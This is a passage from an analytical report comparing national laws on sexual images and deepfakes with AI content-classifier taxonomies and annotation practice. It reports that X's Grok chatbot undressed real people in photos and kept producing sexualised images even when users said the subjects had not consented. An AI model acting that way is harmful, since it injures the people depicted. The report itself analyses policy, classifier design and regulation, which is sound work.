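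These laws govern conduct, so they do not make a novel that describes a rape illegal. In some places, though, laws on images differ in a similar way. In England and Wales, possessing realistic, explicit pornography that portrays non-consensual penetration can be an offence, even if the performers were acting. Germany's section 184a prohibits distributing pornography that depicts violence. A staged scene involving a sleeping person could meet the English definition but would probably fall outside the German one. A category called "sexual violence" would cover this scene in one country but perhaps not in the other, depending on whether the category's author was thinking of consent or force.

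### Consent to an image

In image law, consent concerns making or sharing a particular picture. Consent to sex does not cover taking a photograph, and the American Take It Down Act of 2025 expressly states that consent to a photograph does not cover publishing it.

The table compares how four laws treat generated sexual images of identifiable adults. The EU directive sets only minimum rules, which member states must put into national law by June 2027. Many American states have their own offences.

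| | United States: Take It Down Act | EU: Directive 2024/1385 | England and Wales: Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended | South Korea: sexual-crimes act, Article 14-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image and keeping it | Not covered | Not covered | Offence since February 2026 | Offence |
| Sharing it | Publishing it through an online service | Making it accessible to the public | Sharing it with anyone | Distributing it |
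| Harm or intent | Intent to harm, or actual harm | Serious harm must be likely | Not required for the basic offence | Not required |
| What the image shows | Uncovered intimate parts or explicit conduct | Apparent sexually explicit activities | An intimate state, which can include underwear | Anything that could cause sexual desire or shame |
| Possessing or viewing it | Not covered | Not covered | No general offence | Offence since October 2024 |

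Several of these rules can apply to a single image. Suppose a man generates a realistic nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop. He has committed an offence in England and South Korea but not under the American act or the EU minimum. If he sends it to one friend, he has shared it under English law, but the EU directive covers only material that reaches the public. In South Korea, the friend also commits an offence by knowingly keeping it. Once the man posts the image on a public website, American federal law applies if he meant to harm the woman or did harm her.

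Even then, the EU directive may not apply. Its provision on manipulated material covers images that make a person appear to engage in sexually explicit activities, so it does not clearly cover a nude in which nothing sexual happens. Another provision covers sharing images of a person's intimate parts, and a member state could read that one to include generated images.

South Korea's 2020 law on generated sexual images applied only if the maker intended to distribute them. In 2024, legislators removed this condition and also made it an offence to possess or view such images. South Korea now has one of the strictest laws on generated images, but it still defines rape by force. A developer therefore cannot infer a country's position on image consent from its position on other sexual offences.

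Images of people in underwear or swimwear are also disputed. The English definition of an intimate state includes genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear, while the American definition requires uncovered body parts or explicit conduct. A generated picture of a real woman in her underwear can therefore be criminal in England but fall outside the federal offence in the United States, whatever harm it causes. Bikini pictures are harder to classify even in England, because a bikini covers as much as underwear but people wear it in public.

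All four laws protect real people, and when the adult depicted is invented, there is no one to give or refuse consent. The laws differ in how realistic a forgery must be. The American act applies only if a reasonable person could not tell the forgery from an authentic image, and the English offence covers images that appear to be photographs or films. South Korea's article has no such condition and also covers manipulated voices. An obviously artificial picture with a recognisable face could therefore fall under the Korean law but not the American one.

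A "consent: yes" attribute would be too coarse for these laws. A dataset's compilers would have to record whether the person agreed to the content being made, shared or both, and for which audience. They would also have to keep this record up to date, because a person can withdraw consent later.

Platforms' duties also differ. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues note in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that American and British rules now require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. A shorter deadline gives moderators less time to establish consent. British platforms have also had to prepare for filtering. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

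### Grok's edits of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs of real people with a short text request, and many used it to undress the people pictured or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children. Not every such image would meet every country's definition of CSAM.

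Authorities in several countries acted within weeks, on different legal grounds.

| Authority | Action | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Suspended access to Grok on 10 January 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, on prohibited content |
| Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission | Restricted access on 11 January and restored it on 23 January | Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 |
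| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| California's attorney general | Announced an investigation on 14 January | Concerned non-consensual explicit material |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation, still undecided in early December | Digital Services Act, on systemic risks |

Indonesia's communication ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. It suspended Grok under a broader regulation, whose Article 9 requires providers to ensure that their systems do not contain or facilitate prohibited content (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*, 2026). ANTARA (2026), the state news agency, reported that Grok's return would depend on strict content filters.

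The Malaysian commission had demanded safeguards on 3 and 8 January. The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026) reports that the commission found X's replies insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report images and did not address risks in the tool's design. Section 233 covers obscene, indecent and grossly offensive content, which can include an image even if the person in it consented. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that the commission restored access after X confirmed that it had added the required safeguards.

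In Britain, by contrast, consent could determine whether such an image is legal. *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that Ofcom said the images of undressed people could amount to intimate-image abuse or pornography. Adults in Britain may legally view most pornography, but intimate-image abuse is illegal for everyone. If an adult had agreed to a generated nude of herself, a filter that checked for consent could allow the image in Britain but would still have to block it in Indonesia.

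The British case also depends on who runs the service. Ofcom decided in February that xAI, which built Grok, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to a Digital Policy Alert (2026) timeline. The Online Safety Act treats AI images that users share on a social network like any other user content. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. The duties that apply to an image can thus depend on whether a user makes it in a private app or posts it on X.

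By October, Ofcom had made no finding against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European investigation concerns how X manages risk more than individual images. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although she argues that the chatbot was part of X's service or a related system. The Digital Services Act relies on other EU law and the laws of member states to define which sexual images are illegal, so national differences remain.

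### Which restrictions applied in which countries

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced two more restrictions, which some reports conflated. The first blocked the Grok account from *editing* photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it applied to all users. The second blocked users from *generating* images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes the editing block as worldwide and the generation block as national.

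X did announce a limit by country, at least for generation. TechSpot (2026) names the United Kingdom as one place where it applied. The announcement did not explain how X made the difficult legal judgement of which countries prohibit such images. None of the four laws in the earlier table names bikinis. X chose a category based on clothing and blocked it in some jurisdictions but not others. This is simpler than applying each country's definition, but it inevitably blocks some lawful images and may miss unlawful ones.

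The restrictions were also incomplete. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the Associated Press could still use the editing tool on 15 January through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California also produced images of people in bikinis. The California result is weaker evidence that the country-based block failed, because a bikini image of an adult would generally not meet the federal definition of an intimate image.

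Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Better information about consent would not have been enough to prevent this, because Grok did not act on the information it had.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

Outrage over Grok helped bring about an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes. EU lawmakers and governments agreed to the ban in May 2026, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports. It began to apply on 2 December. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes it as prohibiting non-consensual intimate content, but the legal text is directed at AI systems and the people who supply or use them.

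*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the ban, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has provided "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the content's generation or manipulation. A separate provision covers systems that generate CSAM.

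A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. A person or organisation using a system is liable only if they use it with the aim of making the prohibited material.

The explanatory passages of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added the ban, define the terms more exactly. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity, so most images of people in bikinis or underwear are allowed. It also does not cover cartoonish and physically impossible bodies. It allows changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image, but not making it reveal more of the body.

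The ban therefore covers a nude image of an adult that shows no sexual activity, but the 2024 directive's provision on manipulated material may not. A company that copied its definition from the directive could miss images that its system must now try to prevent. A company that copied X's clothing rule would block pictures that the ban permits.

The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter a profitable business.

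Enforcement will be hardest against the smallest services. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. They found live manipulated images of only eight members. The rest of the count includes pages that linked a member's profile to a nudification tool, requests for images, and search results whose content might have disappeared or never existed, so the figure of 50 measures exposure to the trade more than the number of members shown in existing images. Much of the material was on small, often offshore sites, which European authorities will find difficult to reach. Enforcement also requires coordination between national authorities, the European AI Office and the Commission, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains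 unclear*.

The ban makes filtering part of legal compliance for established AI companies. The explanatory passages list refusal training, prompt guardrails and content classification among the possible safeguards. Under these passages, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

An image classifier can estimate whether a picture is realistic and shows intimate parts. It may also detect that the person is identifiable, especially if the user uploaded a photograph. Evidence of consent has to come from elsewhere, and providers of systems intended for intimate images are legally expected to collect and demonstrate it. A general image generator without such a process will probably refuse every realistic nude of an identifiable person, including those that consenting adults could lawfully make of themselves.

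## How legal terms are turned into classifier categories

How the law treats a sexual image depends on facts such as the age of the person shown, whether they consented, and what someone did with the file. Published classifier categories reduce these facts to a sentence or less. Meta's category for adult material, for example, covers responses that "contain erotica".

The table quotes some current definitions. The wording for Llama Guard, OpenAI and Azure comes from Egal and Taskin's audit of 17 taxonomies. The wording for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes from *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for Arabic language models that uses AILuminate's 12 hazard categories.

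| Taxonomy | Category | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Sex-Related Crimes | Responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the commission of sex-related ..." |
| | Child Sexual Exploitation | Responses that include or describe "the sexual abuse of children", or that enable, encourage or endorse it |
| | Sexual Content | Responses that "contain erotica" |
| OpenAI | sexual | "Content meant to arouse sexual excitement" |
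| | sexual/minors | "Sexual content that includes an individual who is under 18 years old" |
| Azure | Sexual | "language related to anatomical organs and genitals, romantic relationships, and sexual acts" |
| Qwen3Guard | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals", including illegal or unethical acts |
| AILuminate | Sex-Related Crimes | "sexual assault, trafficking, or the non-consensual distribution of intimate media" |
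| | Child Sexual Exploitation | Responses that show "the sexual abuse or exploitation of minors", or that enable or encourage it |
| | Sexual Content | "sexually explicit material, even when not directly associated with criminal activity" |

The next table applies the literal wording of these definitions to the five example items. It does not record what the classifiers do, and it assumes that a service also uses definitions written for text to classify pictures.

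| Item | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Azure | Qwen3Guard | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit photograph of a 19-year-old who looks younger | Sexual Content | sexual | Sexual | Sexual | Sexual Content |
| Drawing of an invented minor | Child Sexual Exploitation, if an invented child counts | sexual/minors, if an invented person is an "individual" | Sexual | Sexual | Child Sexual Exploitation, if an invented minor counts |
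| Sexual-health leaflet for 15-year-olds | None | None | Sexual | Possibly Sexual | None |
| Generated nude of an adult who did not agree | Sex-Related Crimes, where making it is a crime | sexual, if meant to arouse | Sexual | Sexual | Sex-Related Crimes, once someone distributes it |
| Classical painting of a nude | None, unless it is erotica | None, unless meant to arouse | Sexual | Possibly Sexual | None |

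All five taxonomies treat the photograph as adult material because none of the definitions mentions apparent age. That label would be wrong in a country that prohibits explicit images of adults who look like minors. Azure's definition covers every item, including the leaflet. Azure also rates severity, so a service can let mild items through, but the rating does not show whether an item is educational or unlawful.

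### Words that assume a legal system

"Crimes" is the most obvious legal term in these definitions. Llama Guard's category does not specify which country's law applies. A man who generates a nude image of a colleague and keeps it to himself commits an offence in England but not under American federal law, so an annotator must choose a jurisdiction before applying the category to a request for such an image.

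The word "illegal" has almost no effect in Qwen3Guard's definition of sexual content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives rape, bestiality, incest and sexual slavery as examples of "illegal or unethical" acts. Countries define rape differently and disagree about whether incest between consenting adults is a crime, but these disagreements rarely change whether an item belongs in the category, because it already includes any sexual description of people. As a result, the label does not distinguish a lawful love scene from a description of a crime.

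Llama Guard's short definition uses the word "child" without stating an age. A German lawyer could reasonably read it as meaning someone under 14, since the German Criminal Code has a separate offence for images of youths aged 14 to 17. OpenAI sets the limit at 18, which matches most laws on images but fits laws on text less well. A novel with a sex scene between two 17-year-olds meets OpenAI's definition of sexual/minors, but only about half of the countries in the INHOPE survey prohibit fictional sexual text about minors.

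AILuminate's definition, as Abdelnasser and colleagues give it, mentions consent only for distributing intimate media. The EU's ban on nudification systems also requires consent to generating the image. A developer who used AILuminate's category to comply with the ban would miss images that were generated without consent but not yet shared.

Other words depend on a moral standard that the definition does not supply. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, has a category for sexual acts and "other lewd content". "Lewd" is such a word, as is "lascivious" in India's Information Technology Act, and an annotator with only the definition will probably apply their own standard.

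Developers can state such assumptions openly. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes RabakBench, a safety test that Singapore's government technology agency and a local university built for the languages spoken there. Its sexual category cites no law, but its definition of hate cites Article 12 of Singapore's Constitution and the country's fair employment guidelines. Neither source lists sexuality as a protected trait, so the instructions classify abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult, not hate. People elsewhere may object to that rule, but they can at least see where it came from and change it.

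### Merged categories

Developers sometimes merge categories because they lack training data. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves et al., August 2026) presents small classifiers that run on ordinary processors. The researchers reduced AILuminate's 12 hazards to seven categories, one of which combines sexually explicit content, sexual crimes and CSAM. They merged hazards when public data on one of them were too scarce, as with child sexual abuse, or when a classifier would detect them by similar features.

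This makes sense for a filter that only has to block content. It works less well for a service with legal duties, because American law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM but not lawful erotica. According to the category's description, CSAM always receives maximum severity, but the output consists of a category code and a score, and explicit adult material can also score highly. An operator would need a second check to decide which flagged items to report. The category has a single threshold, so lowering it to catch more CSAM would also block more lawful material.

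The developers could probably have kept the distinction. They used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 training prompts, and its standard taxonomy has separate categories for erotica, sexual crimes and child sexual exploitation. If they had stored these finer labels alongside the merged ones, later users could have separated the categories again.

RabakBench merges categories when it compares guard models. Chua and colleagues tested 13 models with different taxonomies and translated each model's categories into their own. RabakBench divides sexual content into "not appropriate for minors" (level 1) and "not appropriate for all ages" (level 2). OpenAI's "sexual" and "sexual/minors" categories each map to both levels.

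Both taxonomies use the word "minors", but in OpenAI's category it refers to people in the content, while in RabakBench's level 1 it refers to readers. An explicit story about a 15-year-old and one about two adults can therefore receive the same RabakBench label, although only the first may be illegal.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the translation is imprecise, and they publish it in full. Their main measure is whether a system flags a text at all, so merging OpenAI's two categories does not affect it. Losing the distinction between those categories would matter to someone who reused the translated labels to train a CSAM classifier.

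### Categories that split content differently

Two taxonomies can be equally detailed and still have categories that do not match. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) made "Sexual Minor" a separate category in *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, rather than a subcategory of sexual content. They expected customers to want to moderate some kinds of content separately. According to Egal and Taskin's audit, NVIDIA defines this category to include grooming, trafficking and child sexual abuse.

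AILuminate puts trafficking under sex-related crimes. A message about trafficking a 16-year-old would belong to "Sexual Minor" in NVIDIA's scheme, and to "Sex-Related Crimes", "Child Sexual Exploitation" or both in AILuminate's. NVIDIA's scheme has no category for sexual crimes against adults, so if the victim were an adult, an annotator would have to choose something like "Sexual" or "Criminal Planning/Confessions". Renaming categories isn't enough to convert one scheme into the other, because the right category depends on the victim's age.

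A mapping can also add a legal judgement that the original label did not contain. RabakBench's category for other misconduct has a second level for illegal activities. Chua and colleagues map Llama Guard's Sexual Content to sexual level 2 (explicit) alone, but Qwen3Guard's single sexual category to sexual level 2 plus illegal misconduct. If both systems flag the same story about consenting adults, both labels become "explicit", but only Qwen3Guard's also becomes "illegal".

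The sexual-health leaflet for 15-year-olds is unsafe under RabakBench's instructions, which place factual sex education in sexual level 1 because it is "a potential concern for those under 16". One of the examples is a sentence proposing to talk about how condoms work. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy, by contrast, did not count sex education as undesired. Singapore's age of consent is 16, which may explain RabakBench's limit, though Chua and colleagues do not say so. However, a country can set its age of consent at 16 and still want 15-year-olds to learn about contraception.

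### Distinctions that the categories leave out

The definitions quoted above omit some facts that matter in law. AILuminate's definition of sex-related crimes mentions distributing intimate media, but no definition mentions making or possessing an image. None distinguishes a private message to a minor from the same words in a novel. None mentions how realistic an image is, which several countries use to decide whether a drawing is legal.

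One cause is that most taxonomies describe content rather than conduct. Of the 144 categories that Egal and Taskin found were defined clearly enough to classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. Grooming offences depend on the adult's purpose and on both people's ages, so a category that describes only the output cannot match them. CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark in the audit, comes closer because it defines some categories by what the user is trying to do. One of these covers requests for image-based sexual abuse, including the manipulation of real photographs.

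The audit also found no category for messages in which a child tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. Azure lists child abuse and grooming under prohibited sexual content, and Llama Guard prohibits descriptions of child sexual abuse. A classifier that follows these definitions might therefore block the child's message as if it were abusive material.

Egal and Taskin tested six consumer chatbots in August 2026 with five invented disclosures of distress or harm. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child asked how to keep a friend's abuse secret, but only one of the other 24 replies clearly recognised harm. The test does show that the problem is not limited to written definitions, but it is weak evidence about taxonomies because it did not show which classifiers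 the chatbots used or whether a new category would have improved the replies.

Sometimes the definition is missing. Of the 30 categories that Egal and Taskin could not classify, 26 come from two sources, Safe-Child-LLM and WildGuard, for which they found only category names. Both sources include a category called "Sexual Content". Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used WildGuard's dataset for training, so whatever its annotators or models understood by "sexual" could influence later classifiers, even though no one can look up what they meant.

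### Why translating labels back does not restore them

When scheme B merges two categories from scheme A, its label no longer shows which of the two an item came from. The table shows what happens to several labels when they are converted using the mappings above and then converted back.

| Label in scheme A | Label in scheme B | Possible labels after translation back to A |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: sexual | RabakBench: Sexual, level 1 or 2 | sexual or sexual/minors |
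| OpenAI: sexual/minors | RabakBench: Sexual, level 1 or 2 | sexual or sexual/minors |
| Llama Guard: Sex-Related Crimes | RabakBench: Sexual, level 2, and illegal misconduct | Sex-Related Crimes or Child Sexual Exploitation |
| Llama Guard: Child Sexual Exploitation | RabakBench: Sexual, level 2, and illegal misconduct | Sex-Related Crimes or Child Sexual Exploitation |
| AILuminate: Sexual Content | Da Cruz Filho and colleagues: sexual content | Sexual Content, Sex-Related Crimes and Child Sexual Exploitation |

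In mathematical terms, the translation is a function *f* that gives two different labels, *a* and *b*, the same result, so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). Any function *g* that translates back must then return the same answer for both, *g*(*f*(*a*)) = *g*(*f*(*b*)), and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

Suppose a dataset has 90 items labelled sexual and 10 labelled sexual/minors, and a developer converts all 100 to RabakBench's scheme. Another developer then converts them back, giving every item the more common label. This is 90% accurate, but all ten items about minors are now labelled as adult content. Labelling every item sexual/minors instead would recover those ten but mislabel the other 90. A conversion can therefore have high overall accuracy even when it loses the category with the most serious legal consequences.

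Da Cruz Filho and colleagues take a third approach and expand their merged category into all of its original AILuminate codes. They accurately call this "lossy but consistent". It treats every item the same way, but it assigns the code for child sexual exploitation to a lawful erotic story.

Relabelling the items avoids some of these errors. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark with 15 categories of unsafe content. They decided that mapping the original labels directly to the new categories caused too much "mismatch and noise", so they had three language models from different companies relabel all 32,460 items. The models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 items. Human annotators decided the remaining 12,327, or 38%.

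That share is large, given that the three models used the same 15 categories. A common taxonomy standardises category names, but models can still interpret the categories differently. Relabelling also cannot add facts that nobody recorded, such as whether the person in a nude photograph agreed to have it shared. Like the mappings above, GuardZoo reconciles the schemes of companies and researchers, not national laws.

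### How Bluesky turns visual classes into labels

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can follow this kind of translation on a working social network. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied the labels Bluesky issued in 2025, including 7.4 million "porn" labels on posts they could retrieve.

Bluesky sends images to Hive, a company that sells moderation classifiers. Hive returns scores for 128 visual classes in 54 groups, and the scores in each group add up to 1. An image might score 0.93 for "sexual activity" and 0.07 for "no sexual activity". A Bluesky program called Automod applies fixed rules to only 16 of the classes. It labels an image "porn" if the score for sexual activity is at least 0.90. Automod checks for "porn" first, then "sexual", then "nudity".

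| Bluesky label | Published description | Default treatment |
|---|---|---|
| porn | "Explicit sexual images" | Hidden |
| sexual | "Does not include nudity" | Warning |
| nudity | "E.g., artistic nudes" | Shown |
| sexual-figurative | "Art with explicit or suggestive sexual themes" | Shown |

The public rules date from April 2024, and Bluesky may have changed them since. They still seem to be a good approximation. When Singh and colleagues ran them on 336 image posts that Bluesky had labelled automatically, the rules flagged 311.

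Information is lost at each step. Under the rule for sexual activity, an image scoring 0.89 gets the same treatment as one scoring 0.10. Hive also has a class for photorealistic nudity and sex acts, but Bluesky's "porn" label covers both photographs and anime-style drawings. Someone applying a law that prohibits only realistic images could not do it from the label, even though Hive's scores contain some of the necessary information.

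Art causes similar difficulty. Posts labelled "nudity" include fine-art photographs and life drawings as well as casual selfies, so the label would not show which posts an exemption for art covers. The "sexual-figurative" label does set art apart, but Bluesky has mostly applied it after users appealed against an automated label, so whether a drawing is labelled correctly can depend on whether the artist complains. The median delay in applying it was 10.8 days, compared with 5.5 seconds for "porn".

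Singh and colleagues also looked for unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones. Two annotators judged 36 of these posts unsafe under Bluesky's policy, although neither Bluesky nor the reconstructed rules had flagged them. In 22 cases, a relevant score was below its threshold. In the other 14, the high scores were in classes that Automod ignores, such as cleavage or generally suggestive content.

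A service could use the ignored classes to adapt the system to different countries. For example, it could write a stricter rule about swimwear for one market without retraining Hive's classifier. It could not write a rule about consent this way, because the sexual classes Automod uses describe bodies, clothing and acts.

Bluesky runs additional labelling services to handle national law in Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. These apply by default to people who connect from those countries. Users can adjust how the main service's labels affect their feeds, but they cannot change the settings of the national services.

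These services issue very few labels compared with the main one, which issued 18.3 million in 2025. Singh and colleagues found 68 labels from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one and 16 from the Brazilian one. The Indian and Russian services had issued none. Delays ranged from days or weeks in Turkey and Brazil to almost a year for a few German posts, which suggests that Bluesky uses the services to respond to official demands rather than to look for illegal content.

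All 115 national labels are instructions to hide or take down a post or account, and none includes a category of harm. A researcher can see that Bluesky hid a post in Germany but cannot tell from the label whether the reason was pornography, hate speech or something else. The labels are therefore of little use for training a classifier to apply German law on sexual content.

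## How annotators apply the categories

Category definitions leave out many facts that matter in law, so annotators have to supply them. Someone who labels nude photographs for a training set usually has the picture and some instructions, but no proof of age or record of consent. The label therefore combines a guess about the facts with an interpretation of the rule.

### Facts that the item does not show

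| Missing fact | Example | What the annotator has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Explicit photograph of a 19-year-old who looks younger | Whether the person is under 18 |
| Agreement | Generated nude of an identifiable adult | Whether that person agreed to its creation or sharing |
| Intent | Friendly message from an adult to a 15-year-old | Whether the adult has a sexual purpose |
| Place | Drawing of an invented minor | Which country's law applies |

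Intent can be hard to infer from photographs too. For *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) held group discussions with four British police employees who had classified images from a convicted offender's collection. The employees struggled with family pictures taken on beaches and pictures that seemed to be from professional studios, because they did not know who the photographer was or how that person knew the child. A file name or a website's name on the picture sometimes helped, but annotators who receive only the image don't have file names.

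Two annotators can disagree about a fact or about the rule. If one thinks the woman in a photograph is 17 and the other thinks she is 19, they disagree about a fact, which her birth certificate would settle. They could also both know that she is 19 but disagree about whether the prohibition covers adults who look like minors, and no document about her would resolve that.

Annotators can also reach the same label for different reasons. One may think the woman is 17, while another knows her age but applies a ban on apparent minors. Both will label the photograph "prohibited", and nobody can tell from the labels that they disagreed about her age and perhaps about the law.

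### Judging age from an image

Even specialists judge young adults' ages poorly. Sixteen paediatric endocrinologists, doctors who specialise in growth and puberty, judged ten pictures of adult women from legal pornographic sites that promoted youthful looks. They put the woman under 18 in 69% of their 160 estimates. The test was deliberately hard, and because all the women were adults, it could not measure how often the doctors would mistake a 17-year-old for an adult. But it closely matches the case of the 19-year-old who looks younger.

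*The difficult issue of age assessment on pedo-pornographic material* (Cattaneo, Ritz Timme and colleagues, 2009) compared medical experts with lay people on a similar task. According to Kloess and colleagues, both groups performed poorly and the experts did no better than the lay people. Cattaneo and colleagues urged extreme caution in using such judgements in court.

People also find it hard to judge younger children's ages from the face alone. Ferguson and Wilkinson (2017), in *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images*, showed 504 people 30 faces of white European children aged up to 16. When participants named an exact age, they were right 16.5% of the time and within a year 42.8% of the time. When they chose one of four age bands, they were right 65.5% of the time. People who worked with children did no better, answering 33% of all questions correctly, compared with 35% for other participants.

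Average errors in estimating age can be fairly small. Ferguson and Wilkinson cite a test on girls aged 10 to 19 in which experts were wrong by 1.63 years on average, lay people by 1.84 and an automated system by 1.47. An error of that size hardly matters for a child of ten, but it could lead an annotator to mistake a 17-year-old for a 19-year-old.

*Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* points out that Germany's additional age limit of 14 makes the task harder for analysts there. That limit falls during puberty, when children of the same age can look very different.

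### How consistently police staff classify images

When most images are lawful, two annotators will agree on most of them even if they flag images at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in the 2017 study. Five coders, a researcher and the four police employees, decided whether each image was an indecent image of a child under British law. None of the four employees did this work in their current job. Each pair of coders had 1,212 to 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them, but kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Both coders in a pair flagged only 30% to 60% of the images that at least one of them flagged.

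The coders mainly disagreed about older children and less explicit images. Kloess and colleagues discussed 36 disputed images with the police employees, and only nine showed prepubescent children, compared with 17 of 20 undisputed ones. At least 22 of the disputed images were in the lowest of Britain's three severity categories, which covers indecent images without sexual activity. The coders therefore had trouble both judging the person's age and applying the rule on what counts as indecent.

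In *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) measured agreement on severity and age separately. Five police forensic analysts who did this work daily gave each of 100 images a severity category and an age estimate. They agreed closely on the category, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two annotators) of 0.91, but less on age. The intraclass correlation for age, which would be 1 if all five always gave the same estimate, was 0.63, and the highest and lowest estimates for an image typically differed by four to five years.

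The result for severity probably makes the rule look easier to apply than it is. All the images came from cases that ended in conviction, so the analysts rarely had to decide whether an image was unlawful, the question that divided the 2017 coders.

The differences in estimated age would not have changed the British verdict, because no analyst put any child above 16. They could have changed the offence in Germany, where the limit is 14. One analyst's estimates went up to 16, while two others never went above 13, so the analysts would have placed at least one image on different sides of that limit.

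Annotators also handle doubt differently. One of the 2021 analysts was reluctant to classify anyone who looked 15 or older as a child, because a jury would also have to be confident that the person was one. A coder in the 2017 study leaned towards including people in borderline images because she felt she did them a disservice by leaving them out, though she thought she might have decided differently on another day. The two could estimate the same age for a person and still choose different labels, much as national hotlines do when they cannot establish an age.

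All five analysts said that age was harder to judge for boys and for children who were not white, and one suggested that this was because most of the images they saw showed white girls. A labelling team that works mainly with images from its own country may therefore misjudge the ages of people from elsewhere more often. Ferguson and Wilkinson's test could not measure this problem because all the faces were white.

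### Annotators in different countries

The British police staff all applied the same law, so their disagreements show little about differences between countries. Two large studies from 2023 and 2024 compared how annotators from different countries judged hate speech and offensive language, which is only indirect evidence about sexual content. Neither study asked annotators to apply different national laws.

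*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) presents CREHate, a set of 1,580 English-language posts. Five people in each of five countries (Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) labelled every post as hate or not hate after reading the same definition. The majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts.

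Much of this disagreement was between individuals, regardless of country. When Lee and colleagues formed random groups of five from the whole pool of annotators, two groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, compared with 78.8% for two countries. Some pairs of countries were further apart, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74.0%. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but culture may not explain all of it, because the researchers recruited the Singaporeans through a platform they used in no other country.

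Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English-language social media comments were. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

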